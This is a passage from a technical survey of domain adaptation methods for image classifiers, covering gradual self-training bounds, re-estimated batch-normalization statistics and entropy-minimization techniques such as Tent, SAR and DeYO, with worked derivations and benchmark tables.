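L_old is the old classifier's loss on the old domain, and L_new is the new classifier's loss on the new domain. α\* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier achieves on the new domain, and B is an upper limit on the typical size of the inputs.

The factor in front of L_old comes from the wrong pseudo-labels. Moving an input by ρ changes the classifier's output by at most ρR, so if the old classifier gets an input wrong after the move, its loss on that input before the move was at least 1 − ρR. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is therefore at most L_old/(1 − ρR). This share counts twice because wrong labels can make the best classifier look worse than it is during training and can also make the chosen classifier look better than it is.

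If ρR is 0.5, the factor is 4. With unlimited data and α\* = 0, an initial loss of 1% could grow to 4%, 16% and 64% in three steps. Kumar and colleagues constructed a sequence of domains in which the loss grows exponentially, so no better general bound is possible under these assumptions. Even without a shift, one round of self-training can double the loss.

Gradual self-training is still better than a single jump in the worst case. In another of their constructions, a source classifier with zero loss gets every input wrong two steps later, and self-training directly on that target doesn't help. Gradual self-training keeps the loss at zero if it starts at zero, the classes remain separable and the unlabeled data are unlimited. Kumar and colleagues also proved that errors need not accumulate when each class is a round Gaussian cluster. If the initial classifier is close to the best one and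 the clusters move slowly enough, gradual self-training with unlimited unlabeled data finds the best classifier at every step.

### A bound that grows more slowly

Exponential growth suggests using as few steps as possible, yet experiments often do better with a moderate number. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it. For T steps with n unlabeled inputs each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

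ε_T ≤ ε_0 + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

Here ε_0 is the source error, and Δ is the average distance between consecutive domains, measured by how far the inputs and labels have to move on average. TΔ is the length of the whole path. The T/√n term comes from fitting each classifier to a finite sample, and the 1/√(nT) term shrinks as the total amount of data grows.

The proof assumes that small changes to an input change the classifier's output and the loss only slightly. Any classifier's loss on two nearby domains then differs by at most a constant times the distance between them. But the same argument applies to a source-only model. The direct distance from source to target is never longer than the path, so its error on the target is at most ε_0 plus a constant times TΔ. The bound doesn't show that gradual self-training beats the source-only model. The evidence for that comes from the constructions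 and experiments of Kumar and colleagues.

The bound is more useful for choosing a path. Fitting errors add up over too many steps, while a few large steps leave many wrong pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues ran gradual self-training with different numbers of steps on rotated digits, digits with shifted pixel values, portraits and a table of forest data. On all four, the target error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased. The bound is also lower when the intermediate domains lie on the shortest path from source to target.

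### Building the missing domains

Often nobody has kept data from between the two domains. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method, GOAT, that constructs intermediate domains. It computes the features of the source and target inputs, finds the optimal transport plan between them, and places new points along the lines that join matched features. If the plan moves a source feature of 1 to a target feature of 2, the halfway domain contains 1.5. GOAT then runs gradual self-training through the constructed domains. Interpolating features usually worked better than interpolating images. Computing the exact plan is slow for large datasets, so GOAT can use a faster approximation.

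The constructed domains contain no new observations. They depend on the assumption that the optimal transport plan matches each class with itself, which a real series of photographs or slides would not require. As with feature alignment, no plan can match every class entirely with itself when the class frequencies differ between the two domains. GOAT's theory also assumes covariate shift in the feature space.

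Other methods create intermediate images or order existing ones. *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) edits random patches of source images to produce a domain between source and target. Wang and colleagues describe IDOL, a 2021 method by Chen and Chao for intermediate data whose order is unknown.

*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate steps between neighboring domains with a continuous movement. Its method, FlowGDA, takes a feature z from one domain and a feature z′ from the next, picks a random point on the line between them, and trains a network to predict the direction z′ − z from that point. The trained network can then move labeled source features toward the later domains. A further loss penalizes moved features that the original source classifier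 mislabels, which discourages movements that mix up the classes.

FlowGDA reached 97.0% on rotated digits, compared with 86.4% for GOAT and 83.8% for gradual self-training. On the portraits, the scores were 87.6%, 83.6% and 82.6%, in the same order. On the forest data, FlowGDA scored 76.1%, but GOAT scored 69.9%, below gradual self-training's 73.5%, so constructed domains can also make results worse. FlowGDA's lead on the digits may be smaller than it looks, because the 83.8% matches the figure from Kumar and colleagues' regularization test, while their main experiment reached 87.9%. FlowGDA also had real intermediate domains to learn from, so its scores don't show how well it would do with only the source and target.

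## How much is gained by re-estimating normalization statistics?

Self-training changes a network's weights and takes many passes over the target data. Another kind of adaptation takes much less computation and replaces only the normalization statistics, the stored means and variances that batch normalization uses to rescale each feature channel. It estimates the new values from target inputs, without labels, a loss or gradients.

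The stored values stop fitting when the images change. For example, a channel that responds to edges might have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on source images. If a new camera halves the contrast, the channel's responses halve too, and their standard deviation falls to 0.5. Normalizing with the stored values leaves them at half their usual size, so the next layer responds as if every edge were faint, and its outputs are wrong too. Blur also weakens the responses to edges. Dividing by the new standard deviation corrects the scale in both cases, but it can't recover detail that blur has destroyed.

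Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, and Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, computed the statistics on test data instead. (A 2016 method, AdaBN, had already done this with the whole target domain.) Nado and colleagues used the current batch alone. Schneider and colleagues also blended its statistics with the stored ones:

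μ = N/(N + n) × μ_S + n/(N + n) × μ_T

σ² = N/(N + n) × σ_S² + n/(N + n) × σ_T²

Here n is the number of target images in the batch, and the prior weight N is the number of images the source statistics count as. Setting N = 0 removes the source statistics, and a very large N gives back the source-only model.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on source data, and mean 2 and variance 4 on target data. An activation of 3 normalizes to 3 with the source statistics, an extreme value, but to (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 with the target statistics, an ordinary one. An even blend of the two, with N = n, has mean 1 and variance 2.5, so the same activation normalizes to (3 − 1)/√2.5, or about 1.26.

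Blending is useful because a small batch gives a noisy estimate. If the images are independent draws, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

(N² (μ_T − μ_S)² + n σ_T²) / (N + n)²

This is smallest when N = σ_T²/(μ_T − μ_S)². In the example, the best N is 4/4 = 1, so the source mean should get very little weight. If the mean had moved by only a quarter of a standard deviation, the best N would be 16. A developer doesn't know the true shift in advance, and it differs between channels. Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

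### Gains on corrupted images

Both groups tested on ImageNet-C and reported the mean corruption error. This is the network's error rate on each type of corruption divided by that of AlexNet, a much older network, and averaged across the types. A network that does as badly as AlexNet scores 100. The standard ResNet-50 used by Schneider and colleagues scored 76.7 with its stored statistics. The table gives its scores with blended statistics.

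| Images per batch (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Even a single image helped when N was well chosen, but it made the network worse than AlexNet when the source statistics had almost no weight. Most of the possible gain came with the first 32 images, after which N mattered little. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also found large gains with about 32 images. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight, and to 50.7% with all 50,000 images of each corruption. Corruption error fell for all 25 standard networks that Schneider and colleagues tried, typically by around ten points. For a ResNet-50 already trained to resist corruptions, it fell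 from 53.6 to 45.4.

Nado and colleagues reached 60.3 with their own ResNet-50 and batches of 100, and larger batches added little. Re-estimation makes each prediction depend on the other inputs in its batch, which an attacker could exploit. Nado and colleagues removed most of this dependence by computing the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and keeping them for the rest, which lowered performance only marginally. On CIFAR-10-C, they also tried new statistics in the last normalization layer only. The network did worse than when it kept the old statistics in every layer, so correcting the last layer can't make up for distortions in the earlier ones.

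The gain depends heavily on the type of corruption. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, repeated the test at medium severity with batches of 128. Re-estimating the statistics raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 46.0% to 64.1% on images with altered contrast, but lowered it from 38.0% to 37.2% on out-of-focus images. That fits the edge example, although accuracy on motion blur rose by 12.5 points.

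Many newer methods still re-estimate normalization statistics. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that its more elaborate method performed worse overall when it went back to fixed source statistics.

### Natural shifts, clean images and large-scale pre-training

Re-estimating the statistics helped much less under other kinds of shift, or made results worse. The table shows the error of a ResNet-50 in percent. The last row comes from Nado and colleagues, and the others come from Schneider and colleagues.

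| Test images | Stored statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| Objects from unusual viewpoints (ObjectNet) | 78.2 | 76.0 |
| ImageNet-C with all corruptions shuffled together | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet (ImageNet-V2) | 38.0 | 41.7 |

New statistics help when all the images in a batch have changed in the same way. In ObjectNet the viewpoint and background differ from picture to picture, and in the shuffled set each image has its own corruption, so one mean and variance can't correct them all. But Nado and colleagues found that with up to 19 corruptions at once, the new statistics still gave better-calibrated probabilities than the old ones.

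ImageNet-V2 has no systematic shift to remove, so the stored statistics are still right and replacing them with estimates from a batch only adds noise. The same is true of clean ImageNet images, where new statistics performed as well as the old ones with large batches and worse with small ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, the error stayed above 99% because the network relies on the wrong features, and rescaling them doesn't help.

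Large-scale pre-training can remove the benefit of re-estimating the statistics. Re-estimation lowered the corruption error of a ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, from 66.6 to 56.7 when the network was trained only on ImageNet. When the same network was pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and the error of a still larger version rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues saw a similar loss with a network pre-trained on 300 million images. They suspect that such a large collection already contains many pictures resembling the corrupted ones, which would make its statistics better than those estimated from a small batch.

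### When consecutive inputs share a class

A batch must be varied as well as large. Suppose that in some channel normal patches average 1 and tumor patches average 3. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 2, and subtracting it puts normal patches at −1 and tumor patches at +1. If a batch contains only one class, subtracting the mean puts that class at 0, whichever class it is. The later layers then cannot use this channel to distinguish an all-tumor batch from an all-normal one. A larger batch does not help if its class frequencies differ from those of the source. With 90% normal patches, the mean is 1.2, which puts normal patches at −0.2 and tumor patches at 1.8.

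Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test data so that each batch contains a fair mix of classes. But a deployed model usually has to process inputs in the order they arrive. A car on a highway encounters mostly other cars, and a sleeping person's motion sensor records the same activity for hours. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured the effect of such ordering with batches of 64. The table gives error in percent.

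| Stream | Source-only model | Statistics of each batch | NOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | 42.3 | 21.6 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, similar classes in succession | 42.3 | 73.4 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 86.1 | 76.0 | 70.3 |
| ImageNet-C, sorted by class | 86.1 | 96.9 | 80.6 |
| Driving images with simulated rain | 12.3 | 35.4 | 10.9 |
| Human activity from body sensors | 62.6 | 68.6 | 51.0 |

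On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the normalization statistics either halved the error or made it much worse, depending only on the order of the images. The last two streams kept their natural order, and re-estimation hurt performance on both.

NOTE avoids the problem by correcting each image separately. For every channel, it computes the mean over the positions within one image and compares it with the stored mean. With L positions, the image's mean varies by chance with a standard deviation of s = σ_S/√L. NOTE ignores differences smaller than 4s. For larger ones, it moves the stored mean toward the image's mean by the amount beyond 4s. For an 8-by-8 grid of positions, a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1, s is 0.125 and the threshold is 0.5. An image mean of 0.3 changes nothing, while an image mean of 2 moves the stored mean to 1.5. NOTE corrects the variance in the same way. The threshold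 matters because an image's average can carry information about its class, which full correction would erase.

NOTE also keeps a memory of 64 recent images, balanced by predicted class:

1. While the memory has room, add every new image.
2. Once it is full, check whether the new image's predicted class is among the most common ones in the memory.
3. If not, put the image in place of a random one from the most common class.
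4. If it is, let the image replace a random one of its own class, with a probability that falls as the stream supplies more of that class.

After every 64 inputs, NOTE moves the stored statistics slightly toward those of the memory and trains the affine parameters. The correction for single images alone reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C to 24.6%. The error was the same for both input orders because the correction doesn't use other inputs. Gong and colleagues built their normalization layer into the network during source training, so their results don't show how well NOTE would work on a model already trained without it.

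Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, made the stream harder by also changing the corruption as time went on. Their method, RoTTA, normalizes every input with a running average:

μ ← 0.95 μ + 0.05 μ_M

The variance follows the same rule. μ_M is the mean over a memory of 64 images. The memory gives each predicted class an equal number of slots and discards old and uncertain images first. RoTTA also trains the affine parameters on this memory, giving older images less weight.

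On CIFAR-10-C, the source-only model had an error of 43.5%, compared with 75.2% for batch statistics, 31.1% for NOTE and 25.2% for RoTTA. On CIFAR-100-C, the errors were 46.4% for the source-only model, 52.9% for batch statistics, 73.8% for NOTE and 35.0% for RoTTA. By the end of that stream, NOTE misclassified about 98% of images. When Yuan and colleagues used ordinary batch statistics in RoTTA, its error on CIFAR-10-C rose to 75.4%. Replacing RoTTA's training procedure with plain entropy minimization raised the error to 78.2%, so good statistics alone were not sufficient.

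A running average is steady but adapts slowly, so 14 updates after a change, the old values still carry about half the weight in RoTTA's statistics. *BP-TTA* (2026) argues that the memory also lags when domains change often. It instead starts from the current batch, removes surplus images of common classes and adds images of rare classes from memory. Tomar (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Learning Under Domain Shift*, clusters incoming images by similarity to separate the mixed statistics. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026), which works with muscle signals, starts with a blend close to the source statistics and gradually shifts it toward those of the live signal.

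### What remains in transformers

Transformers typically use layer normalization, which stores no statistics, so there is nothing to re-estimate. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) explains that layer normalization computes one mean per token (in an image, a small patch) across all its features. The other inputs in the batch therefore have no influence, unlike in batch normalization, which computes one mean per feature across many inputs.

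Layer normalization can leave the shift in place. It removes the shift if a new camera adds 2 to every feature of a token, but if the camera adds 2 to only one feature out of several hundred, the token's mean hardly changes and the shift remains. Schneider and colleagues saw something similar with group normalization, which also computes its statistics within a single input. A ResNet-50 with group normalization had a corruption error of 72.4, which was better than the batch-normalized network's 76.7 with stored statistics but much worse than its 62.2 with re-estimated statistics. However, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that networks with group or layer normalization were more stable under further online training when batches were small, mixed several shifts or had unbalanced classes.

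Benchmark tables can include a score for Tent even when it has not adapted the model. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) points out that the standard code for Tent looks for batch normalization layers. It found none in four networks with layer normalization, so its scores on them were those of the source-only model.

A developer applying the same idea to a transformer has to record source statistics separately. Mehrbod and colleagues store 101 percentiles for each channel, computed from 10,000 source images, and map each batch onto them. If the 40th and 41st percentiles are 0.5 and 0.6 on source data and 2.0 and 2.4 in the batch, an activation of 2.1 is a quarter of the way between the batch percentiles and becomes 0.525. This mapping can correct changes in a distribution's shape as well as in its mean and variance. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, with batches of 128, it raised the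 accuracy of a pre-trained vision transformer from 40.6% to 45.6%. A batch-normalized ResNet-50 went from 19.4% to 32.5% with new means and variances, and to 33.7% with percentiles. On the mildest corruptions, percentiles lowered the accuracy of a group-normalized ResNet-50 from 70.6% to 69.0%. A batch from a single class would presumably cause the same problem as before, since its percentiles, like its mean, depend on its classes.

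The recorded statistics take up little space, tens of megabytes for a vision transformer according to *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026). But computing them requires source data, which a developer who receives only a finished model doesn't have.

Two methods avoid this by shifting feature means toward zero. *Beyond Backbone Backpropagation* (2026) repeatedly subtracts a fraction of each feature's mean from the offset in the layer normalization. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) centers the network's final features at the origin. Using one batch of 64 images, NEO raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%. Centering with images from only one class also improved accuracy on the other 999, which suggests that a corruption moves the features of most classes in a similar direction.

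Danda, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a small network to clean up the images before they reach it. Training brings the distribution of the cleaned images' features closer to that of stored source features. They acknowledge Zhao and colleagues' finding that feature distributions can match perfectly with the classes swapped, so their guarantee requires a good starting point. They start from a network that leaves images unchanged, reasoning that the classifier already gets many corrupted images right.

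## Why does minimizing prediction entropy help, and when does it fail?

Re-estimating the normalization statistics leaves the affine parameters γ and β at their values from source training. Tent also trains these parameters on the target inputs, with prediction entropy as the loss. The procedure of Wang and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Discard the stored source statistics, and freeze every parameter except γ and β.
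2. Normalize each channel with the mean and variance of the current batch, and output the predictions.
3. Average the prediction entropy over the batch.
4. Take one gradient step on γ and β to lower that average.
5. Keep the new values and go on to the next batch.

Tent predicts on each batch before updating the network, so an update can only help later batches. This order limits the added computation to one backward pass per batch. Tent can also run offline, updating the network on all the target inputs before making its final predictions.

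Whether minimizing entropy helps depends on which parameters are trained. When Wang and colleagues let every parameter change, the network never did better than the source-only model. Training only the last layer could help at first, but further steps made results worse. On VisDA, however, training everything except the final classifier reduced the error to 39.6%, compared with 45.6% when training only γ and β and 56.1% for the source-only model.

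The table gives some of the original offline results as error in percent.

| Target data | Source-only model | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| Handwritten digits, with house numbers as source | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent lowered the error by 26.5 points, 23.5 of which came from the new statistics. On ImageNet-C, it lowered the error from 49.9% with new statistics to 44.0% while predicting online, a record at the time. Neither Tent nor new statistics alone helped on ImageNet-V2. Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers, the harder direction between the digit datasets.

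### What one step does to a prediction

With two classes, a network outputs a single number z, the logit, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the first class. The entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

A descent step of size α applied directly to the logit therefore changes z to z (1 + α p(1 − p)). The factor in brackets is always greater than 1, so the logit keeps its sign and moves away from zero, which means the network makes the same prediction with more confidence.

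| Probability p | Logit z | Gradient dH/dz | p after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | −0.097 | 0.623 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −0.198 | 0.916 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.045 | 0.990 |

The entropy gradient is largest at a probability of about 0.82. An input at 0.5 gives no gradient, and a nearly certain one gives very little. With hard pseudo-labels, the least certain inputs have the most influence instead. When the pseudo-label is the first class, the gradient is p − 1, which is −0.4 at p = 0.6 and −0.01 at p = 0.99. Wang and colleagues also tested pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10-C and got an error of 15.7%, slightly worse than Tent's 14.3%.

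### How stronger guesses can correct wrong ones

Minimizing entropy can change predicted classes because all inputs share γ and β. If every input had its own logit to adjust, its predicted class would never change. Suppose an update can only add the same offset to every logit, and a batch contains three patches with tumor probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45. The entropy gradients for their logits are −0.198, −0.198 and +0.050, which average −0.115. A gradient descent step of size 2 therefore adds 0.23 to each logit, which raises the third patch's probability from 0.45 to 0.51 and changes its label to tumor.

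The confident patches correct an error if the third patch contains tumor, but cause one if it is normal. The method therefore needs confident predictions to be right more often than unsure ones, and inputs with unsure predictions to resemble those of the same class with confident predictions. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more accurate on CIFAR-100-C. The change in entropy was much less closely related to the change in the true loss, with a rank correlation of only 0.22.

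Correct predictions matter less than this account suggests. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on ImageNet images with medium noise and measured accuracy on separate images with the same noise. Accuracy rose by 12.38 percentage points. They then removed the 45% of adaptation images that the network had classified correctly at the start and adapted it to the rest. Accuracy still rose by 10.50 points. When they removed all images whose true class was among the network's top ten predictions, accuracy rose by 7.88 points.

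Press and colleagues explain the benefit of entropy minimization by clustering. Lowering entropy pulls inputs with similar predictions into tighter groups in feature space and pushes the groups apart. Even if all the predictions in a group are wrong, they may be consistent enough to bring similar images together, which would provide a useful training signal for the shared parameters.

To test the idea, they ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images. For 16 broad classes, they measured how tight and well separated the clusters were and how far the cluster centers lay from the average features of the source classes. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy rose and while it fell. During the rise, the centers stayed close to the source averages, and tighter clusters went with larger gains (correlation 0.70). During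 the decline, the centers moved away, and accuracy fell more where they moved farther (correlation −0.79). The number of steps before the decline varied by dataset.

This distance matters because Tent leaves the final layer unchanged, so the network still assigns classes according to where the source features were. If a tight cluster moves into another class's region, the whole cluster gets the wrong label. The evidence is correlational, so something else could cause both the drift and the lower accuracy, but this explanation fits how the network works.

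Press and colleagues also compare entropy minimization to expectation-maximization, the alternating procedure that Saerens and colleagues used to estimate class frequencies. Predicting assigns each input to a cluster, and the gradient step then refines the clusters. Unlike ordinary clustering, this also moves the data points' features. In a simulation with movable points, well-placed starting centers led to the right clusters, but displaced centers led to clusters that looked good at first and later mixed the classes.

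Corruption shifts an image's features before adaptation begins. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) showed that training aligns each input's features with the classifier weights of its class. On images with noise or snow, the features of misclassified images lay closer to the weights of a wrong class than to those of the right one, and the gap grew with the severity of the corruption. Minimizing entropy on such an image tends to push its features further toward the wrong class.

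### When one class dominates

Collapse can start from a batch in which most predictions are correct. Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*, analyzed models that label each pixel of an image as foreground or background. Suppose n₀ pixels have logit −a and count as background, n₁ pixels have logit +a and count as foreground, and an update shifts every logit by the same b. At b = 0, the slope of the average entropy is

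(n₀ − n₁)/n × a p(1 − p)

where n is the total number of pixels and p is the confidence that goes with a. If there are more background pixels, the slope is positive and descent shifts every logit toward background. They proved that if the starting confidence is at most about 68%, repeated steps of any size eventually label every pixel as background. The result holds even if every initial prediction was right.

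Higher starting confidence can stop the drift in this model. With 70% background pixels, a starting confidence of 95% and small steps, b settles at about −0.78. The foreground pixels still have a confidence of about 90%, because confident background pixels have only a weak effect on b.

Their experiments on photographs of skin lesions, which often fill only a small part of the picture, fit the theorem. A model that matches images with text scored a Dice overlap of 0.486 without adaptation. Minimizing entropy lowered the score to 0.427 when updating the layer normalization parameters and to 0.006 when updating the text prompts. On a collection of everyday objects with more balanced masks, the same layer normalization updates improved the score.

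Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, proved a bound for any number of classes. Suppose every input in a batch ranks class k first, though perhaps only narrowly. If L is the average entropy of the batch, the average probability of class k is at least

exp(−L)

The bound follows from the definition of entropy, which is the average of −ln p(c) over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. Since −ln p(c) is smallest for the top class k, the entropy H of an input is at least −ln p(k), so p(k) is at least exp(−H). Because the exponential function is convex, the same bound holds for the batch averages. An entropy loss of 0.5 means an average probability of at least 61% for class k, and a loss of 0.05 means at least 95%, so lowering the loss toward zero forces the whole batch into one class.

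That is the right outcome if the batch contains only one class, but corruption can make a mixed batch look the same. Kang and Guo studied models like CLIP, which compare the direction of an image's features with the direction of each class's text features. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike. If all the image features lie within a distance ε of one direction, and that direction's similarity to one class exceeds its similarity to every other class by more than 2ε, the model must rank that class first for every image.

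### Bias before the first update

The imbalance may already be there when adaptation starts. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a network on tumor patches from one hospital and counted its predictions on patches from two others. They did the same with a network trained on ImageNet and tested on two corruptions. The table gives the percentage of inputs in one class of each dataset.

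| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after minimizing entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Medium Gaussian noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Severe fog | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

They attribute the collapse to merging clusters. At hospital 5, the features of more than half the tumor patches had crossed into the region that the classifier labels normal. Minimizing entropy then tightened the merged group as if it were one cluster. Fog may similarly make many pictures look like geysers.

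At hospital 4, minimizing entropy reduced the bias. The model in which all logits move together can't explain this, because in that model the majority always gains at first. But a network can move different groups of inputs in different directions. If most tumor patches still form their own cluster, tightening that cluster can bring back the ones near the boundary. The size of the initial bias thus seems to determine whether minimizing entropy reduces it, though four cases are too few to establish how large the bias can be before the method fails.

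### Averaging over altered copies

MEMO computes its loss from one image instead of a batch. Zhang and colleagues average the predicted probabilities over altered copies of the image and minimize the entropy of that average. If two copies get tumor probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each prediction is confident, but the average is an even split, which has the highest possible entropy. Lowering this entropy requires the predictions to agree as well as to be confident. MEMO can therefore change the predicted class of a single image. If the original gets 0.45 for tumor and most copies get 0.8 or more, the average favors tumor, and the update can raise the original's tumor probability above 0.5.

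The method assumes that the alterations leave the correct label unchanged but disrupt whatever misled the network. Cropping or recoloring a picture may leave a misleading background intact, in which case the network predicts the same wrong label for every copy.

MEMO resets the network after every image, so errors can't build up, but it also learns nothing from earlier images. It is also slow: *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that MEMO took 15.5 hours to process 50,000 images on one graphics processor, while Tent took less than two minutes.

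### Filtering and flat minima

Niu and colleagues tested Tent on severely corrupted ImageNet images that arrived one at a time, had a mix of 15 corruption types, or were sorted by class. On a network with batch normalization, Tent's accuracy was 2.3% or less in all three tests, while the source-only model reached 18.0%. Poor batch statistics explain much of this, but Tent also failed on networks whose normalization does not depend on the batch.

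They recorded what happened to one such network under severe noise. As it began to assign every image to one class, the size of the gradient suddenly jumped, then fell almost to zero. The fall is what the gradient formula predicts once all predictions are nearly certain. The jump suggested that a few inputs with very large gradients had set off the collapse. Niu and colleagues could not simply cap the gradients, because the right limit differs between networks and corruptions. Their method, SAR, works as follows:

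1. Discard every input whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum. For 1,000 classes, the limit is 2.76.
2. Compute the gradient for the remaining inputs, and move the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises entropy fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to the original parameters and take a descent step with the second gradient.

Steps 2 to 4 favor flat minima, regions where a small change in the parameters hardly changes the entropy, so a misleading update does less damage. The table gives accuracy in percent.

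| Network | Test images | Source-only | Tent | MEMO | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group normalization | One at a time | 30.6 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | Mixed corruptions | 30.6 | 13.4 | 31.2 | 38.3 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | Sorted by class | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
| Vision transformer | One at a time | 29.9 | 47.7 | 39.1 | 56.3 |
| Vision transformer | Mixed corruptions | 29.9 | 16.5 | 39.1 | 57.1 |
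| Vision transformer | Sorted by class | 29.9 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 58.0 |

Tent's effect varies widely between corruptions, which averages don't show. With the transformer and images sorted by class, Tent raised accuracy from 29.1% to 54.4% on defocused images but lowered it from 6.7% to 1.4% on one kind of noise.

In a separate test of SAR's parts on the same stream, the entropy filter raised the transformer's average accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, and the search for flat minima raised it to 54.5%. A reset triggered by very low average entropy brought it to 58.2%. SAR needs the reset because a collapsed network also has low entropy that hardly changes with its parameters, so a flat region is not necessarily an accurate one.

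The filter assumes that uncertain inputs do the harm. Press and colleagues found that Tent still worked well after they removed the images with the most reliable predictions, which also had low entropy. This seems to contradict the assumption, but they used medium noise, one corruption and shuffled images, conditions in which Tent rarely collapses. Filtering may be unnecessary in those conditions and still prevent collapse on harder streams. A later version of SAR, described in *Adapt in the Wild*, adds penalties on the features to keep them from collapsing.

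### Confident for the wrong reason

Discarding uncertain inputs can't help when the network is confidently wrong. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) examined this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. A network trained on these pictures can rely on the background instead of the bird. Among images of the bird-background combination with the lowest accuracy, the quarter with the lowest entropy had the most errors.

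For a linear classifier, one can work out which inputs do harm. Let v be an input's features and ŷ its predicted class, either +1 or −1. An entropy step changes the classifier's weights in the direction ŷv. If m₊ and m₋ are the average features of the two classes in the target domain, the step narrows the gap between their average logits when

ŷ v · (m₊ − m₋) < 0

Suppose the two features measure how much the shape looks like a water bird and how much water is in the background. In a target domain where the usual backgrounds are reversed, water birds average (0.8, 0.2) and land birds average (0.2, 0.8), so the difference between the class averages is (0.6, −0.6). A land bird on water has features (0.2, 0.9), and the network labels it a water bird. The dot product of its features with the difference is 0.12 − 0.54 = −0.42, so learning from this image makes the classes harder to separate. The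 condition doesn't involve the network's confidence.

DeYO, proposed in the same work, adds a second check. It shuffles patches of the image and measures how much the probability of the predicted class drops. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the prediction depended on the object's shape, and DeYO trains on the image. If it falls only to 0.90, DeYO discards the image despite its low entropy. DeYO gives more weight to accepted images with lower entropy and larger drops.

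The table gives accuracy in percent on the worst group in each of two datasets. In the second dataset, the network classifies digits whose color is a misleading clue, and random guessing would get 50%.

| Method | Waterbirds | Colored digits |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 64.9 | 20.1 |
| Tent | 54.1 | 9.8 |
| MEMO | 50.5 | 6.2 |
| SAR | 53.4 | 12.4 |
| DeYO | 73.9 | 67.4 |

All the methods without the shape check lowered accuracy on the worst group. Tent's overall accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changed, from 83.2% to 83.0%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop in the worst group.

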